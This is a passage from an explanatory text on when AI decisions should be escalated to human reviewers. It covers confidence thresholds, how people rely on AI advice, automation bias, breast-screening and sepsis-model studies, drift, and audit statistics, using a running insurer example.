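The insurer has the same problem with the 30 wrong decisions among its 600 claims scored 0.95. Raising the threshold to 0.96 would catch them only by sending all 600 claims to the clerks. A threshold can be even less useful with Jev. In Brom and Weigang's tests, Jev gave one option a probability of 1.00, rounded to two decimals, in about three quarters of its answers. They also found that changing a single character could overturn a decision to which Jev had assigned a probability of 0.9999.

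An operator can instead escalate based on the stakes. In the quoting assistant by Liu and Du, any quote with a profit margin below a fixed floor or a discount beyond the salesperson's authority goes to a manager, regardless of the models' confidence. These rules covered 42.5% of decisions. The assistant settled 38.0% automatically and sent the remaining 19.5% to the salesperson because the models' confidence was too low.

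The cost rule supports such overrides. If a wrong decision could cost £10,000 and a review costs £10, the threshold is 99.9%. The insurer would need about 3,000 correct decisions in a row to certify that level of accuracy with the test described above. Few insurers have that many labelled claims of one expensive type, so an instruction to review every such claim is easier to defend than a threshold they can't check.

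Reversibility matters for the same reason. An insurer can correct a delayed refund with an apology and a payment, but it may never recover money paid to a fraudster. The insurer can sometimes make an action reversible, for example by holding large payments for a day. Errors then cost less, so the threshold for acting can be lower and the system can handle more claims.

Rules based on stakes miss cases that nobody anticipated. Liu and Du counted 49 risky quotes that their fixed rules did not cover. Of these, 23 went to the salesperson because of the models' confidence, and the models escalated another 11 to the manager, but 15 got through. The remaining option for errors that look both safe and certain is to have people check a random sample of automatic decisions. If the insurer's clerks check 30 of the 600 high-scoring claims each day, they will catch only one or two of the day's 30 errors,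 but over a few weeks they will learn how often decisions scored 0.95 are still correct.

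## Telling people how sure the system is

When the insurer's system escalates a claim, the clerk usually sees its recommendation along with the file. The review is worth doing only if the clerk can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and how the system presents its uncertainty can make this easier or harder.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Let a be the system's accuracy on the claims that clerks review. If the clerks follow a share f of its right decisions and correct a share r of its wrong ones, then

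accuracy after review = a × f + (1 − a) × r

The system is right on 230 of the 400 claims that the insurer escalates and wrong on 170. In earlier examples, we assumed that the clerks get 5% of these claims wrong, which would happen if they overruled 10 right decisions and missed 10 wrong ones. If they still overruled 10 right decisions but corrected only 60% of the wrong ones, they would miss 68 and make 78 mistakes in total, an error rate of almost 20%. The cost rule for imperfect reviewers would then lower the insurer's threshold from 70% to about 55%.

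These shares also give clerks credit for agreeing with decisions they would have made anyway. Campagner et al. (2026) list stricter measures, which require the person's own answer before they see the advice. One is how often people switch when they were wrong and the advice is right, and the other is how often they keep their answer when they were right and the advice is wrong.

Measuring people's trust in a system or satisfaction with it doesn't show whether they rely on it appropriately. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 27 students solve visual puzzles in three stages. The students were right 37.0% of the time working alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after reading or viewing an explanation. An operator who measured only their confidence would have wrongly concluded that the explanation was the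 useful part, because confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale from 1 to 5) but rose to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

### What readers infer from the wording

Someone who reads only a model's text has to guess how sure the model was. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people guess. Across two experiments, 301 participants read a model's answers and explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

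| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers of the explanations did little better than chance. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, which the first two models answered.

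In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and the hedges in them. Readers were most confident after long explanations, which had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, less confident after short ones, and least confident after a single sentence giving the answer. But the extra text didn't help them find errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence. If the insurer's model starts writing longer letters, customers may believe them more without any better reason to.

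Readers were least confident in an answer after reading "I am not sure", more confident after "I am somewhat sure" and most confident after "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that matches its wording to its confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. For all three models, readers' estimates in this subset were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

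However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A clerk can use a hedge to decide which letter to check, but still needs a way to find the right answer.

### Percentages, labels and past cases

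A percentage is more precise than a hedge, but people interpret the same percentage differently. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues note in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that one earlier study treated 75% as high confidence and another treated it as medium. They therefore used the labels high, medium and low. In their experiment, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, answering each one alone before seeing advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time.

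Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence, and by 2 points when the labels were reversed. The paper calls these conditions calibrated and miscalibrated, but the experiment is closer to a test of discrimination, since it varied whether right or wrong advice got the high-confidence label.

Participants' usefulness ratings depended more on how much confidence the label expressed than on whether the label was fitting. On a four-point scale, they rated advice labelled high-confidence at 2.48 and advice labelled low-confidence at 1.87. Ratings differed much less between advice with fitting labels (2.21) and advice with misleading ones (2.09). If an insurer let its clerks vote on which display to use, they might therefore choose the one that shows the most confidence.

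A system can also show how accurate it has been on similar cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other displays. In the study, 272 people judged whether each of 40 individuals earned more than $80,000, based on facts such as age, job and education. A control group had no AI help. The others saw predictions from an AI that was right on 32 of the 40. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw one of three additions: the AI's overall accuracy of 80%, its confidence in that prediction, or both its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar individuals.

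The researchers chose the AI's eight errors so that four came with a suitably low confidence figure and four with a misleadingly high one. The last two columns of the table give the odds of following a wrong prediction, relative to the group that saw only the prediction.

| Display | Average accuracy | Odds when the figure was low | Odds when the figure was misleadingly high |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – |
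| Prediction alone | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| With overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| With confidence | 82.5% | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| With accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Only the last two groups were significantly more accurate than people working alone. Telling people the overall accuracy made them follow the AI more, but by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. The insurer had this problem at the start, when it knew only that its system was right on 80% of claims.

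*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) summarises this study for doctors and recommends showing the record on similar cases, which it describes as especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The original results only weakly support that claim. Both displays made people more likely to follow a wrong prediction that came with a high figure. The increase was smaller for the record on similar cases, but the difference was not statistically significant, so an insurer could reasonably choose either. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right, while a clerk may not find out for months, if ever.

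People may learn to judge their own certainty better from an AI that understates its confidence than from one that reports it accurately. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a sign of cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw cautious probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy, another saw well-calibrated ones, and a third saw only its answers. Only the first group became better calibrated, with an ECE 0.046 lower than before, mainly because they stopped giving such extreme estimates. Their accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did. This could matter for training new clerks, but it is a poor reason to understate confidence on live claims, because the experiment did not test decisions made with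 the AI present.

The insurer could also show the clerk a range, such as a repair cost of £900 to £1,400, or a conformal set of the options that remain plausible. The clerk can then see the alternatives, which a single percentage does not show. But when a claim has only two possible decisions, the set {approve, reject} is no more informative than the word "unsure". Cohen and colleagues tested a fuller display that gave a probability for every possible answer, and found that how useful it was depended on the task.

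### Explanations that people can check

In their second study, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten visual puzzles each. The AI was right on six of the ten. Students working alone answered 24.6% of the puzzles correctly. The four groups that saw the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5% right, with no significant differences among them.

In one study, students who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities corrected 37.5%. However, the differences in error correction across the study's four groups were not statistically significant (p = .055), and each group had only 20 students, who each saw four wrong answers. *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (SmarterArticles, 2026) recounts that the first version of the study's paper was called "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase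 confidence and reliance. The authors withdrew that framing in an August 2026 revision.

Their third study suggests the opposite. They gave 80 students logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
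| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations significantly improved accuracy over every other display, possibly because readers can compare an explanation of a verbal argument with the argument itself, but have to translate an explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes. The probabilities were also less informative here, because the model often assigned very high probabilities to its wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues caution that the task, the model and the style of explanation all changed between the studies, so they cannot isolate the cause.

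Other research also suggests that ease of checking matters. SmarterArticles describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants, in which people relied less on a wrong AI when its explanation made checking easier. For the insurer, this favours quoting the policy clause with its page number over giving a fluent paragraph about what a photograph shows. Orson Xu, lead author of a study of medical AI, says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner.

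### Silence and "I don't know"

The system could also withhold its recommendation when it is unsure. Cohen and colleagues used answers from their visual puzzle study to estimate the effect of a related policy, which accepted the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise kept the student's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%. But the students had already seen the AI's answer and probabilities. If the system had withheld them, the students would have had to work alone, and students working alone were right only 24.6% of the time. The estimate therefore probably overstates what withholding recommendations would achieve on puzzles this hard.

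The case for silence is stronger when the best response is to admit ignorance. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. They asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let people decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong, so following it could not be a sensible way to save effort.

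In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. When the advice appeared automatically, they were 35% without AI and 1% with it. In the experiments that measured accuracy, people with no money at stake answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. Confidence, measured in only one experiment, rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it.

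Paying people 10 cents for a right answer and deducting 10 cents for a wrong one helped a little. In the third of these studies, it raised the share of "I don't know" responses among people with AI from 2% to 8%, and their accuracy from 11% to 16%. People without AI still declined to answer far more often.

The advice in these experiments was wrong by design, and Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right. In that case, answering more often could be reasonable. Still, the risk is real for the claim about the swollen floor. A careful clerk might ask the customer for more evidence, but a clerk who sees "reject" on the screen might decide without it. The insurer would lose little by hiding the recommendation on such claims, because with two possible decisions and a score of 0.50, it is no more informative than a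 coin toss.

### The reviewer's own error rate

A clerk is also part of the system, and the clerk's error rate depends on what the rest of the system shows them. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. It can lead a clerk to accept a wrong recommendation, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. If the system prompts a clerk to check whether a policy covers a flood, the clerk may get that right but overlook a wrong excess in the same letter.

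*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how wrong recommendations affected 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

The AI helped on average. Without a time limit, the experts' mean error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, and with the limit it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But it is also clinically important whether a sample contains at least 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (about 7%), an expert's estimate moved from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong side, matching the AI's error. In 29, the expert's estimate moved from the wrong side to the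 correct one.

The 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those in which the AI was right, so when the AI was wrong, it misled experts more than 7% of the time. But some experts might have gone from a right estimate to a wrong one on a second attempt even without AI, and how many is unknown because no group repeated the task without it.

Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, with 19 in each condition, but it raised their average error from 19.4 points to 27.8. The experts also gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were short of time. Rosbach and colleagues note that a ten-second countdown is different from the pressure of a long queue, which an insurer's clerks would face.

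The effect was much larger in a test with more obviously wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
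|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were staged, so the results can't be read as error rates in a real clinic. But they show that experience reduces automation bias without removing it.

People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected right advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A warning that makes clerks more suspicious could therefore lead them to follow less wrong advice but reject more right advice.

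*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research that found false alarms are a common cause of such disuse. Alert fatigue occurs when reviewers receive so many false alarms that they stop reading them properly. The insurer's threshold affects how likely this is. Clerks find an error in about two of every five of the 400 claims with low scores. If they reviewed the 600 claims with high scores, they would find an error in one of every 20 and would have good reason to expect the next recommendation to be right.

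The experiments above provide little evidence about that kind of work. The AI was wrong in 20% to 50% of cases in most of them, and participants worked for a short time. A clerk who sees one error in 20 cases, day after day, may well miss a larger share of the errors.

### When a human in the loop makes a system safer

Human review does not guarantee fewer errors, though many rules treat it as a safeguard. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization's principles leave the final medical decision with people, and that the EU AI Act requires continuing human oversight of diagnostic AI. In the LSAT study, three of the four groups were less accurate than the AI they were reviewing. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was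 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

Review reduces the number of errors when the reviewer corrects more of them than they introduce:

(1 − a) × r > a × (1 − f)

This condition becomes harder to meet as the system improves. On the insurer's 600 claims with a score of 0.95, a clerk who overrules just 2% of the right decisions will introduce about 11 errors, and must therefore correct at least 12 of the 30 wrong decisions to reduce the total number of errors. The formula treats all errors as equal, so a reviewer who makes several small mistakes but stops one ruinous payment may still make the system safer.

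The reviewer needs knowledge or evidence that the system lacks, but doesn't have to be more accurate overall. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), an AI classified 80% of medical cases correctly, while participants working alone got 53% right. Yet more than half of the participants were right on two of the three cases the AI got wrong. A clerk who is less accurate than the system can help in the same way, but only if they have a way to know when to overrule it.

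Checking must also be easy enough that people will do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested annotations and corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra effort. An insurer that lets clerks approve a recommendation with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it gives them a reason to let errors through.

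According to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*, asking people to decide before they see the recommendation reduces over-reliance. It doesn't eliminate over-reliance, since participants in the study by Fregosi and colleagues answered first and still followed wrong advice that came with high confidence. Deciding first also takes longer, so the insurer could reserve it for expensive claims. It could also give clerks enough time and an explicit option to mark the evidence as inconclusive.

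The insurer can test its own review by adding past claims with known outcomes to the clerks' queue, some with wrong recommendations. If the clerks correct 60 of 100 wrong recommendations, their true correction rate is probably between 50% and 70%. Suppose they also overrule about 4% of correct recommendations, a review costs £10 and an error costs £40. Reviewing claims scored 0.50 is then worthwhile only if the clerks correct more than about 54% of the wrong recommendations. For claims scored 0.65, they would need to correct about 80%.

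## Escalation in working systems, and how it decays

Breast screening offers the best evidence of what happens when a score decides how many people review a case. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Double reading is hard to sustain because many countries are short of radiologists, and only about five or six of every 1,000 women screened turn out to have cancer. Two large studies used an AI's risk score to direct the radiologists' attention.

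### The Swedish trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled women at four sites in southwest Sweden in 2021 and 2022. Software randomly assigned each woman's images to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

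1. An AI system, Transpara version 1.7.0, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10.
3. For scores of 8 to 10, the radiologists read the images unaided, then read them again with marks on the suspicious areas.
4. The radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Their instructions were to recall anyone in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

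Every examination had at least one human reader, and the score determined only whether it got a second. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI-supported group, the cancers were heavily concentrated among the highest scores.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers detected | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

About 7% of the examinations contained 85% of the detected cancers. The table may slightly overstate how well the score performs, because the radiologists could see the score and gave examinations that scored 10 a second reading.

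Single reading might have missed cancers, so the researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if AI-supported reading had found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 for double reading, and the trial continued.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers and readings for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the later results. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening identified, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

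| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers. Twenty-three of those 76 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and might never have harmed the woman, so a higher detection rate alone is weak evidence of benefit.

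Interval cancers are a stricter test. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last one. They are the closest measure of the errors that remain in screening, although many were not visible on the earlier images. Lång and colleagues cite reviews in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

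The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of at most 20%, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was just below that. The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower than with double reading, so the result doesn't show that AI-supported reading prevents interval cancers.

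### The German study

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI system, made by Vara, had two thresholds. It tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal and provided a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged the images in that second group clear, the software showed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The system gave no prediction for the remaining examinations.

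Radiologists saw 2,233 of these warnings and changed their assessment after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues believe those cancers would otherwise have gone unnoticed, though the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software. Some used it to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the harder ones, partly because the AI software lacked a zoom feature. The researchers therefore could not directly compare examinations read with and without the AI software, and had to replace their original analysis plan. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group, given the radiologists involved and the AI's prediction.

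| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjustment reversed two of the three comparisons. The adjusted detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). To check for remaining bias, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, which should have had no effect. The estimated effect was 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so bias could still explain much of the result.

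MASAI assigned participants at random, so any differences between the two groups, including ones nobody thought to measure, were due to chance. An observational study such as PRAIM can adjust only for differences the researchers have identified, and in PRAIM they learned of an important one from conversations with users. But MASAI took place at a single reading centre, with one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. PRAIM covered 119 radiologists and five makes of machine, so it gives better evidence of how widely such a system might work.

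Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would happen if nobody read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. The reading workload would fall by 56.7%, and the detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than without AI. They assumed that the only cancers lost would be the 20 that radiologists found among 154,891 tagged examinations in the AI group. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those without a prediction. In the control group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI would have tagged, nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The numbers are small and the groups differ, but the tag may have led radiologists to look less carefully.

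The study also deferred counting interval cancers to a follow-up after two to three years. Until then, the number of cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed is unknown.

### A sepsis model that fell short

Hundreds of US hospitals use a model from Epic, which supplies medical records software, to predict sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version. In 2021, researchers at the university tested it on nearly 40,000 hospital stays and measured an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts for almost one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

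The two figures are based on different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and ignored alerts that came after the clinician had acted. A hospital needs to know about cases its staff have not yet noticed, so the lower figure was the relevant one.

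A later study, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version used the same fixed coefficients at every hospital, while the second trains on local data.

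*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
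| Patients above that threshold who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. But Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. Even with local training, the same score meant different things at different hospitals. By Epic's count in August 2025, 731 hospitals used the second version and more than 100 organisations still used the first.

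### Language models in primary care

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examines a language model that gave advice inside the patient records of 16 clinics in Kenya between July and September 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). Clinicians were meant to filter out such advice, but 67 harmful recommendations appeared in the final records. The tool also helped to remove risks that came from the clinicians themselves. In 118 records, the clinician's original notes contained a risk that was fully removed in the final version.

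*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a 2026 trial that randomized groups instead of individual patients, measured how clinicians responded to escalation. The system's language model raised a red alert when it classified the information a clinician had recorded as incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the model's output definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8%, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%.

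Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions justified in only 28.4%. The trial found no evidence of a difference in antibiotic prescribing or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure. An insurer could likewise escalate the right claims and gain little if its clerks don't act on them. The review of red alerts can't show how often the model raised no alert when the clinician had made a mistake.

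### Why a threshold stops working

A system that worked well at first can get worse while its threshold stays the same. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because patients, treatments and ways of recording data all change.

A change in the mix of cases is enough to raise the error rate at a given score. At a score of 0.95, the error rate was 15% for flood claims and 3% for car claims, but only 100 of the 600 claims with that score were flood claims. Suppose that after a stormy winter 400 of the 600 are flood claims. The system will then make about 60 errors on the flood claims and 6 on the car claims, for an error rate of 11%, while the scores and the number of escalations stay the same.

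The base rate of error can also change. Suppose a rise in repair prices makes the system wrong on 40% of all claims instead of 20%. Assume its scores separate right decisions from wrong ones as well as before, so that 15% of wrong decisions and 71% of right ones still get a score of 0.95. The insurer keeps its threshold at 0.9.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among 1,000 claims | 200 | 400 |
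| Claims handled automatically | 600 | 488 |
| Wrong among them | 30 (5%) | 60 (12%) |
| Claims sent to clerks | 400 | 512 |
| Wrong among them | 170 (43%) | 340 (66%) |

The error rate among automatic decisions more than doubles, because twice as many wrong decisions and fewer right ones score above the threshold. The clerks also receive 112 more claims than they have time to review. If they could review every escalated claim with their usual 5% error rate, the residual error would rise from 50 claims to about 86. If the insurer instead let the system decide the 112 highest-scoring escalated claims, about 66 of those decisions would be wrong, and the residual error would reach 146 claims.

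A supplier's update can change what a score means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers, which screening had missed, with that score stayed at about 45%. A clinic that gives a second reading to every score of 10 would probably benefit from this update, but another update could lower the scores of dangerous cases. Vara updated its AI models three times during the 20 months of PRAIM. Customers who aren't told about an update will be using a threshold chosen for a different model.

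Escalation can also decay because the reviewers change. Lång and colleagues warn that automation bias may increase once studies have shown the AI to be safe, because radiologists may come to rely on it too heavily. If the insurer's clerks grew careless and their error rate on the 400 escalated claims rose from 5% to 10%, they would let through 40 errors instead of 20, even if the claims, the model and the threshold stayed the same.

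### Monitoring step by step

*Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* notes that a validation is a snapshot and proposes checking predictions continuously as their outcomes arrive. An insurer could do this as follows:

1. For every claim, record the score, the threshold, the versions of the model and prompt, the type of claim and who made the final decision.
2. Each day, check the figures that don't require correct answers, such as the number of escalations, the spread of scores and the mix of claims. When the error rate doubled, escalations rose from 400 to 512. After the storms, only the mix of claims would reveal the change.
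3. Pick a random sample of the automatic decisions and have clerks decide those claims again without seeing the system's answer.
4. Compare accuracy with confidence for each range of scores and each type of claim.
5. Compare the results with alarm levels set in advance, and attach an action to each alarm.
6. Keep testing the clerks with claims whose outcomes are known.

MASAI's limit of 3 cancers per 1,000 women was an alarm level of this kind. The researchers also watched the overall recall rate, which was available much sooner. A drop below its usual 2.1% could mean that radiologists were missing cancers.

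Suppose the insurer audits 30 automatic decisions a day. At an error rate of 5%, it should find about 15 errors in ten days. If it sets the alarm at 23 errors, chance alone will trigger it in about 3% of ten-day periods. At the new error rate of 12%, the insurer should find about 37 errors in ten days, and the alarm is almost certain to go off.

### Labels from escalated cases

Without the random audit, the insurer would learn almost nothing about its automatic decisions. Clerks work out the correct answer for each escalated claim as part of their job, so those claims get labeled without extra work, but nobody would check the others. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

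Escalated cases are a poor guide to the rest because the system escalates them for being difficult. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) tested eleven compressed language models, which passed their uncertain decisions to uncompressed ones. The compressed models disagreed with the uncompressed ones on 45.3% of the decisions they escalated and 2.9% of those they kept. Similarly, the insurer's system is wrong on 43% of escalated claims and 5% of the others. After the storms, the error rate on the other claims would rise to 11%, while the rate on escalated claims might not change.

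Complaints can't replace an audit, because a customer whose claim the system wrongly rejects will often object, but one who receives money by mistake probably won't. An insurer that counted complaints could conclude that its system was too strict when most of its errors were overpayments.

### How many audits are enough

An audit that finds no errors does not prove that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the probability that n randomly chosen decisions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which such a clean audit would happen only 5% of the time:

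(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, and it explains why a promise of 99% accuracy required about 300 claims. To show that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the insurer needs about 3,000 audits with no errors. One error raises the bound to about 4.7 / n, so the insurer would then need about 4,750 audits to show the same thing. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which generalizes this calculation to any number of errors.

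A system is likely to pass only if its true error rate is much lower than the rate it has to demonstrate. If its true error rate is 1 in 3,000, it has a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 audits without an error. At 1 in 30,000, the chance is about 90%.

The rule also assumes that nothing changes while the audits are under way. At 30 audits a day, 3,000 audits take 100 days, and an update to the model on day 60 would mean starting again. The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across all claims. If 500 of the 3,000 audited claims were flood claims, the bound for flood claims would be 3/500, or 0.6%. For failures much rarer than 1 in 1,000, audits alone become impractical.

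### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A successful warning can make a model look wrong. Suppose the insurer also uses a fraud model, which flags 100 of 1,000 claims, and 30 of those 100 are fraudulent. Investigators phone the 100 customers, and 15 of the 30 fraudsters withdraw their claims. The records will then show only 15 frauds among the 100 flagged claims, so the model will seem to have been right 15% of the time when it was actually right 30% of the time.

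Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, describe this problem in hospitals, where doctors treat the patients that a model flags and so prevent the outcome it predicted. Their correction adds the prevented cases back:

true share correct = observed share correct + prevented cases / flagged cases

For the insurer, this gives 0.15 + 15/100 = 0.30. Nobody can count the prevented cases directly, so the method estimates them from the treatment's effect and the change in how often doctors use it. It worked well in simulations, but it depends on the untestable assumption that the researchers have accounted for everything that influences both treatment and outcome.

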